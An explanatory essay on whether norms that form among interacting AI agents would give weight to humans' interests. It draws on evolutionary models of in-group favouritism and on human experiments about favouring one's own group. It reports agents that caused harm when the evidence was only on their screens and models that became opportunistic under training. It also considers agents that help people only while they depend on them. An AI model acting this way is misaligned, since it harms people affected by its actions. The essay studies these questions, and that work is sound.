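# Would norms learned in AI agent societies extend moral consideration to humans?

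## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. This definition roughly follows the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). An agent society is a population of such agents that interact repeatedly and can affect one another's results. Over time, its members can develop norms, or shared rules, about whom to help, trust and punish. Humans often take no part in forming these norms but may still be affected by what the agents do. Whether the norms would cover humans is an open question.

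In a hypothetical case, eight agents share a pool of computing time. Each day one of them receives ten spare hours and divides them between itself and one other agent. At first the splits are uneven. After some weeks every agent gives away five hours, because an agent that keeps eight later gets only two from the others. Then a human researcher with a job to run joins the pool for one afternoon, and the agent with the ten hours has to divide them with the researcher.

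The weeks of fair sharing do not show how the agents will treat the researcher, because several rules fit the record equally well. The agents may have learned to split evenly with anyone, only with agents that do the same, only with those who could hold back hours next week, or only with the seven names in the log. These rules lead to different behavior only when the researcher arrives, because the researcher has no record of splitting evenly, cannot hold back hours next week and is not named in the log. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a related laboratory case, in which 64 agents form one group and learn that the other group consists entirely of humans.

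### Norms, and who stands outside them

A norm is a shared pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and may enforce. If everyone in a population contributes to a common fund, the contributions alone cannot show whether they are following a norm, calculating that contributing earns favourable treatment, or simply imitating others. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, therefore ask each agent privately, after every round, what it thinks others typically do (its empirical expectations) and what it thinks one ought to do (its normative expectations). They acknowledge that asking is also an intervention, because the answers go into the agent's later prompts.

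A sanction is a reward or penalty that a member receives for keeping or breaking a norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, make sanctions part of the definition: a norm, for them, is a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, with observable sanctions behind it and no physical barrier. In their test world a newcomer can walk out through the forbidden door. A red X then marks it for one step and its score drops. The newcomer's reward at each step is

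R = R_task − λω

where R_task is what it earns for its own errand, ω is 1 if the community sanctions the move and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the penalty. An agent that maximises R will keep the norm whenever the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it. The interests of anyone whom the norm might protect appear nowhere in the formula. In NormGym there are few such interests to find, since Li and colleagues made all 50 of their norms arbitrary on purpose, and some of them tie doors or seats to the colour of an agent's shirt. An agent could be excellent at learning norms and learn one that shuts somebody out.

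A convention is a norm that only settles which of several equally good options everyone uses, such as a name for an object. Usage varies, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) separates conventions from social norms because nobody expects a sanction for breaking a convention. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that conventions spread purely through precedent and cannot restrain behaviour that individuals otherwise favour, whereas norms can. This distinction matters for the researcher's five hours because agents lose nothing by agreeing on a name, so their agreement is little evidence that they would give anything up.

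An agent's in-group is everyone it classes as part of its own group, and its out-group is everyone it classes as part of another. In-group favouritism means treating in-group members better than out-group members in otherwise equal circumstances. A parochial norm requires cooperation with the in-group only. An outsider is anyone who took no part in the interactions in which a norm formed. The researcher is an outsider however the agents class humans, and they might well class the researcher as in-group for using the same pool. A rival team that has bargained with the agents for months belongs to the out-group but is not an outsider, because it helped form the norms.

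*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms by their scope. A family's way of celebrating birthdays has narrow scope, while the rules of behaviour in public places have generic scope and hold among people who are mostly strangers. Those strangers still share a culture and its habits of approval and disapproval, but a human visitor to an agent society may not share either with the agents.

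### Moral consideration and how to measure it

Moral consideration means giving a being's interests weight in one's choices, even when doing so leaves one worse off and without expecting a return. According to the philosophical chapter *moral status*, an interest is something that can be promoted or set back, so that matters go well or badly for whoever has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* emphasizes that the being must matter for its own sake, so a good deal of decent conduct does not count as moral consideration. Kant, for example, argued against cruelty to animals because it might make people cruel to one another, which gives animals some protection but not for their own sake. Similarly, an agent that treats people well only because they can switch it off is not doing so for their sake, and it would have no reason to continue if they lost that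 ability.

According to the encyclopedia, full moral status demands that others observe a stringent presumption against interference and, on some accounts, gives them strong reasons to aid and to treat fairly. Three kinds of behaviour in an agent can serve as rough counterparts to these demands.

One sign of moral consideration is giving something up for another. The cleanest test is a division of points in which the decider loses whatever it gives away. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the result. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, explain that because the recipient cannot respond, the division should mostly reflect the decider's preferences rather than its expectations about the recipient's behaviour. The usual minimal-group task for language models involves no such sacrifice. It sorts agents into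 arbitrary groups and has them divide points between members of each, and the prompt states "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." When Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, added an option to keep points, most of the favouritism that a bare label had produced disappeared. For the same reason, generosity to humans is suspect when the agent has nothing to give up.

Refraining from harm is harder to see because it leaves no trace. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a kitchen that students will use afterwards. A robot that pursued only its recipes could empty the cupboards and still finish every dish. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues trained agents to avoid such harm by adding a term to their reward for the future returns that others can expect. The weighting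 can be set from self-centred to selfless. Others' interests do become part of what these agents maximise, but only because the designers put them there.

Researchers also have to measure harm by what agents do, because what an agent knows or says is a poor guide to how it will act. *SEAM* (2026) reports that computer-use agents refused to cause a harm when someone stated it, but caused the same harm when the evidence of it was only on their screens, even though they saw that evidence and could recognise the harm.

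The remaining behaviour is heeding or informing those affected, for example by stopping when a bystander objects or by warning the researcher, before the job fails, that the hours have run out. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) attributes failures of current agents partly to the lack of a stakeholder model, a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions might affect and what it owes to each. This measure is the least closely related to the philosophers' list. It is probably closest to fair treatment, because an agent can hardly give comparable interests equal weight without knowing what they are.

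### Two things that resemble consideration

Cooperation for a return can look like kindness. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, use "cooperation" for behaviour that benefits someone else and "altruism" for a willingness to give up one's own payoff to benefit another. Cooperating is in the self-interest of two players who reciprocate if they are likely enough to meet again. Reputation extends this to strangers. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, cite a standard result: helping only those with a good record can persist against simple free riders if qb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the giver and q the probability of knowing the recipient's record. If someone has no record among the agents, q is zero and the inequality fails however large the benefit. If q is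 small but above zero, the benefit has to exceed c/q, which is many times the cost.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, show how to use behaviour to distinguish the motives. They write about AI models dealing with other models, but the same reasoning applies here. An agent that gives up credits for another may be hoping for a favour later, so the gift alone doesn't show concern for the recipient. An experimenter can vary whether the recipient will ever learn of the decision. If the agent gives less when the recipient won't, at least part of the giving was meant to earn a return. The experimenter can also swap the recipient for another that is equally able to repay. A change in giving then suggests that the agent cares who the recipient is, apart from any return. No change is inconclusive, because the agent may value both recipients equally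 or value neither. Replacing an agent with a human is a swap of this second kind, but humans and agents are seldom equally useful to an agent, and the inference fails if their usefulness differs.

Skill at working with a partner is different from moral consideration. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines cooperative intelligence by an agent's success in reaching mutual gains with a wide range of co-players. This definition leaves out cases where the person gains and the agent loses. *CooperBench* (2026) treats coordination as an ability that strong individual performance does not guarantee, and reports that agents did much worse together than one agent alone with the same total workload. An agent may be considerate but bad at coordinating, or may use its understanding of people to take all ten hours.

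### How an agent acquires a norm

Training with reward can encode a norm in an agent's weights, the numbers in its network that determine its responses. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let every agent see all sanctioning events. They gave each agent a classifier that sorts observed behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motivation to punish in line with the group. A norm learned this way stays with the agent when it enters a new setting. If the agent then meets a human, its behaviour depends on how the network responds to something its training never contained.

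A language-model agent is a large language model with a role, a memory and actions to choose from. It can learn a norm without any change to its weights by reading its interaction history, the record of earlier rounds that it can see when it decides. In Chen's societies, each line of this record shows who gave how many points to whom, with team names, and an agent has about thirty such events after ten rounds. Without the record, the agent loses whatever it learned from it. Leibo and colleagues' theory similarly distinguishes explicit norms, which work in context through memory, from implicit norms, which are stored in the weights. In their theory, repetition can move a norm from memory into the weights. Developers could cause the same transfer by training a new model on an old model's interaction histories.

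Selection and copying can also spread a behaviour across generations. Vallinder and Hughes start with twelve agents, each of which writes a strategy for a donation game. After twelve rounds, the richer half survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the cycle runs for ten generations. Strategies that earn more therefore tend to spread, and since no humans play, treating humans well has no effect on which strategies spread. Vallinder and Hughes point out that deployment would differ because users and developers favour agents that do their tasks well. That gives customers some influence over what spreads, but it gives none to people who are merely affected by the agents.

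Vallinder and Hughes concede that behaviour may drift because new agents rewrite the strategies in a consistently biased way, regardless of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this weakness by including a comparison population without selection. It also withholds the market's rules from its agents so that they cannot strategise about them.

### Why the starting point matters

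An agent trained from scratch on reward alone has never met a human or read human writing. If a person enters its world, that person is, to the agent, another player, perhaps with unusual habits. Any fairness the agent shows the person must have carried over from its dealings with other agents.

A language model is trained first on an enormous body of human writing and then to be helpful to people. Leibo and colleagues build their theory on this kind of actor, which already has a culture before it interacts with anyone. Human writing contains a great deal of moral teaching, but it also records people denying moral status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and the disabled, a history that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions briefly.

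It also makes results hard to interpret. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that when language-model agents converge on a norm, it may have emerged from their interaction or may simply have come from the training text. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using arbitrary norms. That isn't possible here, because consideration for humans is about the least arbitrary norm there is, and it appears in countless versions in every large model's training text. A better method is to compare the choices the same model makes in the same situation with and without a history among agents.

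For agents trained from scratch, the question is whether a norm can extend to humans at all. Language models already start with some consideration for humans, so the question is whether interacting with other agents strengthens or weakens it. It could do either. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with cooperative leanings became opportunistic under standard reward training with other agents.

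### Kinds of evidence

Evolutionary models can show whether a parochial or generous norm is stable under stated payoffs, but not whether any existing system has either. Studies of human groups can show whether, and under what conditions, norms formed inside a group extend to strangers. Adapting these studies to AI requires care, however. When *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) translated a well-known human study of fairness into an experiment with AI agents, the choice of model and even the language of the persona descriptions significantly changed the agents' judgements.

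Reinforcement-learning experiments offer the tightest control, since the experimenter knows everything the agents have encountered, but they take place in small artificial worlds, mostly without people. Experiments with language-model agents can put a human on the other side of the division, but this human is usually a description in a prompt, and an agent may treat a described person differently from a real one. Agent populations outside the laboratory deal with real people who have something to lose, but observers have no control group, and an agent that treats someone badly may have learned to do so from other agents or may be following its owner's instructions.

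## Evolutionary models of cooperation within and between groups

Evolutionary models of cooperation are simulations or equations in which simple players follow inherited or copied rules and collect payoffs from one another. The more a player collects, the more often it passes on its rule. The players have no attitudes beyond these rules, so the models show what payoffs can produce without any dislike of strangers. The models quite often produce players that help their own group and refuse to help anyone else.

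### The arithmetic of helping an outsider

The figures here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that helping costs the helper c = 1 and is worth b = 3 to whoever receives it, and that help of the same value comes back with probability p. Helping pays on average if

pb > c

which with these numbers means that p must exceed one third. The condition qb > c for helping by reputation, which Vallinder and Hughes cite, has the same form. Inside the group, where members meet often and remember one another, let p be 0.6. The helper then gains 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 on average. For an outsider who will probably not come back, let p be 0.1. Helping now brings 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7. A player that helps members and refuses outsiders will earn more than one that helps everybody.

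Suppose instead that the outsider has some power and, if the player refuses to help, imposes a penalty of 2 with probability 0.5. Refusing then lowers the player's payoff by 1 on average, while helping lowers it by only 0.7, so the player is better off by 0.3 if it helps.

This is compliance rather than moral consideration, because the outsider's interests still have no weight in the decision. If the outsider needed the help ten times as badly but could return no more than before, the advantage of helping would still be 0.3. If the chance of a penalty fell below 0.35, the player would go back to refusing. A player that gave the outsider's benefit b a separate weight w would add wb to the sum, and would help even without a penalty whenever w exceeded about 0.23.

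In the models, p is higher inside the group for different reasons, and so different changes make cooperation more general.

### Neighbours who are relatives

In an influential model by Hammond and Axelrod (2006), favouritism towards one's own group evolves because of location. Players live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap round. Each has one of four visible tags, such as a colour, and inherits two instructions: whether to help players with its own tag and whether to help those with any other. The four possible strategies are humanitarian (help everyone), selfish (help no one), ethnocentric (help only players with the same tag) and traitor (help only players with other tags).

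At the start of each cycle, one player with random traits arrives in an empty cell. Every player starts the cycle with a 12% chance of reproducing and decides whether to help each of its neighbours (at most four). Helping lowers the helper's chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three, the same ratio as in the worked example. Players then reproduce into adjacent empty cells, and each trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating in the offspring. Each player then has a 10% chance of dying. After 2,000 cycles, about 75% of the players are ethnocentric, 15% humanitarian, 8% selfish and 2% traitorous. Doubling or halving the main parameters changes these shares only slightly.

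Humanitarians do well at first, taking a clear early lead in 16 of 50 runs, because most players are still surrounded by others with the same tag, whom both humanitarians and ethnocentrics help. The grid fills up after about 300 cycles, and clusters with different tags meet. Ethnocentrics along the borders then receive help from humanitarian neighbours and give none back. When the ethnocentric strategy is absent from the start, humanitarians end up as more than four fifths of the population. Helping everyone can therefore beat selfishness on this grid, but it loses to selective helping.

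A serious objection to reading this as a model of prejudice is that the tag works mainly as a sign of family. Offspring settle next to their parents, so a neighbour with the same tag is a relative 89% of the time. If players meet four random members of the population each cycle, 86% of them end up helping no one and only about 10% are ethnocentric. Defenders of the model reply that early humans lived mostly among people close to them, and that people today still deal disproportionately with those nearby. That makes the grid less artificial, but it doesn't show that tags would matter among unrelated strangers.

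Cooperation on the grid also does not depend on the tags. In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, Bausch (2015) found that more cooperation evolves when the groups are removed from the model, and that the original results are sensitive to the assumptions about geography.

Mobility is one of those assumptions. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* reports that ethnocentrism diminishes as mobility increases, and supports the modelling with survey data from US states. A likely reason is that players who move around no longer have mostly relatives for neighbours. But mobility can also have the opposite effect. In *The Rationality of Prejudices*, Chadefaux and Helbing (2012) studied players who meet repeatedly and can see one another's traits, such as age or wealth, but don't know how these relate to behaviour. Players who generalised from one carrier of a trait to others learned quickly,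 and did especially well when the population changed fast, as it does under high migration or birth rates. Together, these results suggest that mobility makes a group more open to outsiders only if players can still learn about newcomers as individuals and don't have to judge them by their group alone.

### War between groups

Clusters on the grid compete only for empty cells, whereas groups in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) can fight each other. Each player carries two hypothetical genes. One determines whether the player is altruistic, and the other determines whether it is parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Each generation has 20 groups of 26 players, numbers meant to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago.

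Each generation, every group meets one other. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by that of the other, so two groups that are each 90% tolerant have a 19% chance of hostility. If the meeting is peaceful, each tolerant player gains a little from every tolerant player on the other side. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who do all the fighting. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. A defeated group also loses a share of its survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference in parochial altruists' shares, so with a difference of 20 percentage points, it loses half of them. The winners' offspring take the empty places.

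After the meetings, altruists contribute to a common fund that benefits their whole group. Players then reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

Within a group, altruism and parochialism are both handicaps. An altruist gets back less than a tenth of what it contributes, and a parochial player misses the gains from peaceful exchange. Even so, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most players are tolerant and not altruistic, only 4% are parochial altruists, and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of players are parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can move from the peaceful state to the warlike one in fewer than 200 generations. Groups with many fighters replace groups with few, and this advantage outweighs what each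 fighter loses by fighting. According to Choi and Bowles, neither trait would have survived without the other.

Choi and Bowles argue that this process does not require an implausible amount of bloodshed. In their model's warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of an estimate drawn from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. They concede that there is no evidence for the two genes, and that teaching can redirect or even override parochialism in real people.

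Larger groups and more migration make the groups more alike. Wars then become rarer and less decisive, and parochial altruism declines. The typical member of the resulting peaceful population deals with outsiders because both sides gain, but gives nothing up for them or for its own group. Tolerant altruists, who one would expect to make sacrifices for insiders and outsiders, remain rare in both peaceful and warlike populations. In this model, less conflict therefore brings more cooperation with outsiders, but players are no more willing to make sacrifices for them.

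### Reputation and double standards

Groups can also close themselves off without fighting. In indirect reciprocity, players help those with a good reputation, so who gets help depends on how observers assign reputations. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a rule under which a player earns a good reputation by helping someone with a good reputation or refusing to help someone with a bad one, and earns a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Under a milder rule, called standing, a player earns a bad reputation only by refusing to help someone with a good one.

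Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, applied rules like these to a population divided into groups. Players know the personal reputation of everyone in their own group, but they give all members of another group a single shared reputation. Three judgements are involved, and each may follow a different rule:

- how a group judges members for their treatment of other members
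- how a group judges members for their treatment of outsiders
- how outsiders judge the group as a whole.

Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of judging rules and behaviour to see which could resist deviants.

A combination can sustain some cooperation against single deviants only if b·r > c, where r is the share of encounters inside the group. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of encounters must be internal. In one set of tests, which also included whole groups of deviants, 270 combinations were stable and had full cooperation within groups. Players also cooperated with outsiders fully in 18 of these, half the time in 12, and never in the other 240. Masuda's analysis is static, so these counts don't show which outcome would emerge or how often.

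Refusing to cooperate with outsiders lowers the average payoff. With the values from the worked example, if 60% of encounters are internal, each player averages 2 under full cooperation and 1.2 under complete favouritism. Favouritism can still be stable because members apply a double standard. They condemn a player for refusing a good member but accept the same refusal when the victim is a good outsider. When observers have to use one rule for all three judgements, only full cooperation remains stable, and the rule is either standing or stern judging. Members then hold one another to account for how they treat outsiders. Refusing an outsider does other members no direct harm, but it damages the group's reputation.

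Masuda concludes that urging individuals to treat outsiders better is of little use unless the judging rules also change, because favouritism and full cooperation are never both stable under the same set of rules.

The model assumes that all groups share the same rules, which Masuda admits is less natural for groups that have little contact. However, the outcome stays the same if some groups judge their own members by standing and others by stern judging.

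Ingroup favouritism can emerge even without a double standard. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, modelled players who act on reputation alone, regardless of group. Players share information about reputations only within their own group. Favouritism still emerged, and it was strongest under stern judging. That rule probably makes errors spread, because if a group wrongly rates an outsider as bad, any member who helps the outsider is rated bad too. An individual record that every group can read should weaken the effect, because an outsider's good conduct would then count wherever it took place.

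### Prejudice as a badge of membership

In Masuda's model, the double standard is either present or absent from the start. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018) let it evolve. Their model has 100 agents, usually divided into five fixed sub-populations. In each of the 5,000 rounds per generation, one agent may help another at a loss to itself. To decide, it compares the other's reputation, on a scale from −5 to +5, with its own. It first multiplies an outsider's reputation by 1 − α, where α is its own level of prejudice, from 0 to 1.

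The strategy that comes to dominate is to help anyone whose reputation is at least equal to one's own. An unprejudiced agent with a reputation of 3 would therefore help an outsider with a reputation of 4. If the agent has α = 0.5, it counts the outsider's reputation as 2 and refuses to help, and its own group regards the refusal as legitimate. An agent's in-group consists of those in its sub-population with the same α, so their attitude to outsiders partly defines the group.

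After each generation, every agent has a 10% chance of copying another's strategy, and it is more likely to copy agents that earn more. All agents begin with no prejudice. Prejudice appears within 10,000 generations, and agents mostly play with and copy members of their own group. Prejudiced agents keep what they would have given to outsiders and maintain a good reputation within their group, while unprejudiced agents continue giving to outsiders who return nothing.

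Whitaker and colleagues then held two of these habits fixed to see the effect of each. Prejudice stays low if more than about 80% of games are with outsiders, because agents then need outsiders' help and so need a good reputation among them. Copying from the whole population, not just the in-group, also reduces prejudice, and it raises cooperation.

Overall cooperation is a poor guide to how outsiders fare. At a cooperation level of about 0.7, average prejudice can be 0.1 or less when nearly all games are between groups, but 0.6 to 0.7 when 80 to 90% of games are within the group and agents copy almost entirely from their own members.

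Established prejudice is hard to reverse. When every agent starts out fully prejudiced, dividing the population into more sub-populations reduces prejudice, because the few agents that become unprejudiced are then more likely to meet unprejudiced outsiders. This works only if about 90% of games are with outsiders. Prejudice also increases when sub-populations are unequal in size. With 90 agents in one and 10 in the other, prejudice spreads quickly through the smaller one as agents copy each other, and then reaches the larger.

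The model's design favours prejudice in one respect, because agents can discount outsiders but cannot overrate them. In a population that starts with α at zero, the first mutations in α can therefore only add prejudice. The same mutations occur in the runs with frequent outside contact but do not take hold, which partly answers this objection. Helpers in the model also give up a lot, 70% of what the recipient gains, and Whitaker and colleagues expect less prejudice when helpers give up less.

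### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Whitaker and colleagues suggest that populations of autonomous machines could develop prejudice, because their simulated agents needed little intelligence to develop it. How likely this is depends on how closely real AI agents resemble the players in the models.

The grid model is more relevant to AI agents than to people because AI agents can be copied. Most neighbours in the model are relatives, which is a weakness when it is used to explain human groups. But a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and these may well deal mainly with one another. The AI model's name would then indicate common descent at least as reliably as a colour does on the grid. However, players on the grid multiply because their neighbours help them, whereas companies decide how many copies of an AI agent to run. Helping its own copies therefore spreads an agent's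 behaviour only if the help affects that decision. Evolutionary models apply more directly when designers select agents by what they earn from one another, as Vallinder and Hughes did.

Agents can also copy strategies without reproducing, which is closer to the process that *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) examines. If they copy from anywhere, Whitaker's results suggest there would be less prejudice. But many agents run for a single task and then stop, so others have little time to learn about them individually. Chadefaux and Helbing found that judging others by their group is advantageous under those conditions.

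AI agents need not compete as groups, and without group competition, parochial altruism cannot evolve among them through war. Commercial rivalry could produce a milder form of the same process. If one company's agents lose their customers, copies of a rival's agents could take over the work, much as the winners of a war settle the losers' land. The out-group would then be the rival's agents, while people would be the customers.

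The main reason for optimism in these models is that agents depend on people. Agents need humans for hardware, electricity, tasks and permission to run, so their position is like that of Whitaker's agents when most of their games are with outsiders. In the worked example, dependence raises both the chance of a return and the chance of a penalty. But it protects people only while agents depend on them. If a larger share of agents' encounters come to be with one another, favouring the in-group becomes more advantageous.

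None of the four models includes someone who can neither repay nor punish. Their outsiders are the same kind of player but belong to other groups. When agents affect a person who has no power over them, p is zero, there is no penalty, and an agent that helps loses the full 1.

Masuda's rules could still lead agents to help people who can do nothing in return, although Masuda did not study this case. A group's reputation changes only when one of its members has the chance to help an outsider, so a group whose members never have that chance keeps its initial reputation. If agents began by rating humans as good and judged one another by a single standard, an agent that refused to help a powerless person would lose its good reputation among the other agents, and with it their help. However, the agents would still be acting for the sake of their reputations, and the model cannot explain why they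 would rate humans as good to begin with.

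## How far human cooperation extends to strangers

People rarely refuse to cooperate with outsiders altogether, as players in the evolutionary models often do. In experiments with money or points, people give a good deal to strangers, including foreigners, and on average somewhat more to members of their own group. Psychologists disagree about why people favour their own group, and the proposed reasons include expecting favours in return and a need for self-esteem. The cause matters for AI agents because software could easily learn to expect favours, but it is less obvious that it could need self-esteem.

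### The minimal-group task

In the 1960s, a leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they had conflicting interests, for example over land or jobs. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested whether people would favour their own group even without such a conflict, and described the results in a 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. In his first study, 64 schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15, estimated how many dots they saw on a screen. Experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an overestimator or an underestimator. In the second, 48 boys chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and learned which painter's group they were in. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, explains that the experimenters actually assigned the groups at random, and that no boy knew who else was in his group.

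Each boy then divided money between two other boys, never himself, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He chose from fixed pairs of amounts in a booklet, designed so that different aims would lead to different choices. Suppose the pairs run from 7 points for a member of his own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. A boy who wants as much as possible for his group picks 19 and 25, and one who wants equality picks 13 each. One who wants the biggest lead for his group picks 7 and 1, although this gives his own side 12 points fewer than 19 and 25 would.

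Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that participants reliably favoured their own group, and cared more about its lead over the other group than about the amount it received. Fairness also influenced their choices. The favouritism persisted when Billig and Tajfel openly assigned people to groups by chance, so it does not require a belief that members have something in common.

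Critics objected that the participants may only have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, since the task drew attention only to groups. Tajfel and Turner reply that very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that the objection doesn't explain why merely mentioning groups would suggest competition more readily than fairness. One possible explanation is that participants bring norms of loyalty from ordinary life. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise a review of four decades of such studies, in which reminders of loyalty or competition increased the bias and an emphasis on equality reduced it. Most of the participants were university students in rich countries.

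### How much more people give their own group

A meta-analysis of 212 experiments by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) found that people cooperated more with members of their own group. The average difference was 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). If cooperation is roughly normally distributed, a random person facing an in-group member will cooperate more than a random person facing an out-group member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

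Partiality is weaker when people have little to gain from it. The effect was d = 0.19 in dictator games, where the recipient can do nothing in return, and d = 0.42 in situations where each player's result depends on what the others do.

Nationality produces a gap of similar size. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested 18,411 people. Each made twelve decisions with twelve partners, who were compatriots, foreigners or people of unstated nationality. In each decision, participants had ten units and could give any number to the partner, who received double that amount and had the same choice. They gave about 41% of their units on average, and about 0.3 of a unit more to compatriots than to the others (d = 0.22). The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. Most participants played for imaginary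 money, but real payments in three of the nations made no difference to the favouritism.

Individuals vary a lot around these averages. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* includes a reanalysis of the same data, in which 48% of people gave most to compatriots, 32% gave more to foreigners and strangers, and 20% treated them all alike. Each person made only four decisions per type of partner, so chance must account for some of this spread. Some real groups show no favouritism on average. In *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, an experiment in a mentoring programme, 68% of participants made the same choice whether their partner came from their own centre or another. The rest split evenly between favouring their own centre and favouring the other.

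Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) found a much larger effect in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*. They assigned 1,850 people to groups using a colour-identification task, then had them choose repeatedly between a selfish option and one that cost them a little and helped another player more. The odds of choosing the generous option were 4.57 times as high when the other player was in the same group. Someone with a 20% chance of being generous to an out-group member would have a 53% chance with an in-group member. The groups were not quite minimal, because participants first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus, which probably increased the favouritism. Participants who were more generous in general also distinguished more sharply between the groups, so generosity inside a group is poor evidence of impartiality.

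People can give outsiders less without wanting to harm them. Both Balliet's meta-analysis and Romano's experiment attribute this difference to favouring one's own group, not to hostility towards the other. *Parochial reciprocity* likewise argues that little evidence shows people harming out-groups unconditionally, and that people instead retaliate for actual or anticipated attacks on their group.

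### Whom third parties protect

A norm of fairness protects outsiders better if bystanders enforce it on their behalf. Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) tested this in Papua New Guinea with members of two neighbouring groups, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, who were not hostile to each other. One player, the divider, received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decided how much to give a recipient. A third player, the punisher, had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 kina on punishment. The divider lost 3 kina for each kina the punisher spent. All three knew each other's group but not who the others were.

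The commentary *Beware of the Others?* (2006) compares punishment in the four combinations of players:

| Players from the same group | Player from the other group | Punishment of unfair division |
|---|---|---|
| all three | none | strong |
| punisher and recipient | divider | strongest |
| divider and recipient | punisher | weaker |
| divider and punisher | recipient | weaker |

Punishers mainly protected recipients from their own group, whichever group the divider came from. They were also more lenient towards dividers from their own group, and dividers gave less when they expected this leniency. If AI agents regard one another as their group, an agent that treats a human badly in front of other agents would be in the position of the divider in the last row, who shares a group with the punisher but not with the recipient.

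The norm still applied to outsiders to some extent. In every combination of groups, dividers shared something and punishers punished unfair divisions, with heavier punishment for more unequal ones. But much of what outsiders received depended on the threat of punishment. Bernhard and colleagues estimated that 57% of the average gift within a group was voluntary, compared with 20% of the average gift to an outsider. These figures are uncertain because they inferred them from how gifts varied with the punishment dividers expected, and did not run the game without punishers.

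### Group identity or expected returns

Tajfel and Turner attribute the favouritism to people's wish to think well of themselves. Part of a person's self-image comes from the groups they belong to, and a group looks good only in comparison with others, so people can feel better about themselves by putting their own group ahead. This explanation, known as social identity theory, accounts for the boys who gave up points to gain a lead. It also fits an experiment by Turner in which people divided money or points between themselves and someone else, and took relatively less when the other person was in their group.

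The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed a rival theory, bounded generalized reciprocity, in which people expect indirect reciprocity within their group and so help other members to protect their own reputation. *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Karp, Jin and colleagues, 1993) argues that participants in the minimal-group task are trying to earn more for themselves. Each participant's money comes from other people's decisions, and if everyone favours their own group, joining in seems sensible. The strategy cannot work, because nobody can see what anyone else has given. When Karp and colleagues made this obvious to participants, the favouritism disappeared.

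Later experiments tested the theories against each other by varying whether the partner knew about the shared group. A favour may earn goodwill if both people know that they share a group, but not if only the giver knows, although the giver's identification with the group should be the same in both cases. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, ran a dictator game under both conditions, and their results supported the reciprocity theory, which predicts favouritism only when both people know. Yamagishi's laboratory also found that givers showed favouritism when only they knew, if their computer screen displayed a painting of eyes, presumably because the eyes gave them a sense that someone was watching.

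In *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity*, 89 participants responded to a partner who had already cooperated fully, so they did not have to guess what the partner would do. They still favoured their own group only if the partner knew the participant's group. Since they had nothing to fear from the partner, this points to a concern for reputation. *Group membership team preferences and expectations* reports a similar pattern in a different cooperation game. Players consistently favoured their own group when knowledge of group membership was shared, but one-sided knowledge had no systematic effect.

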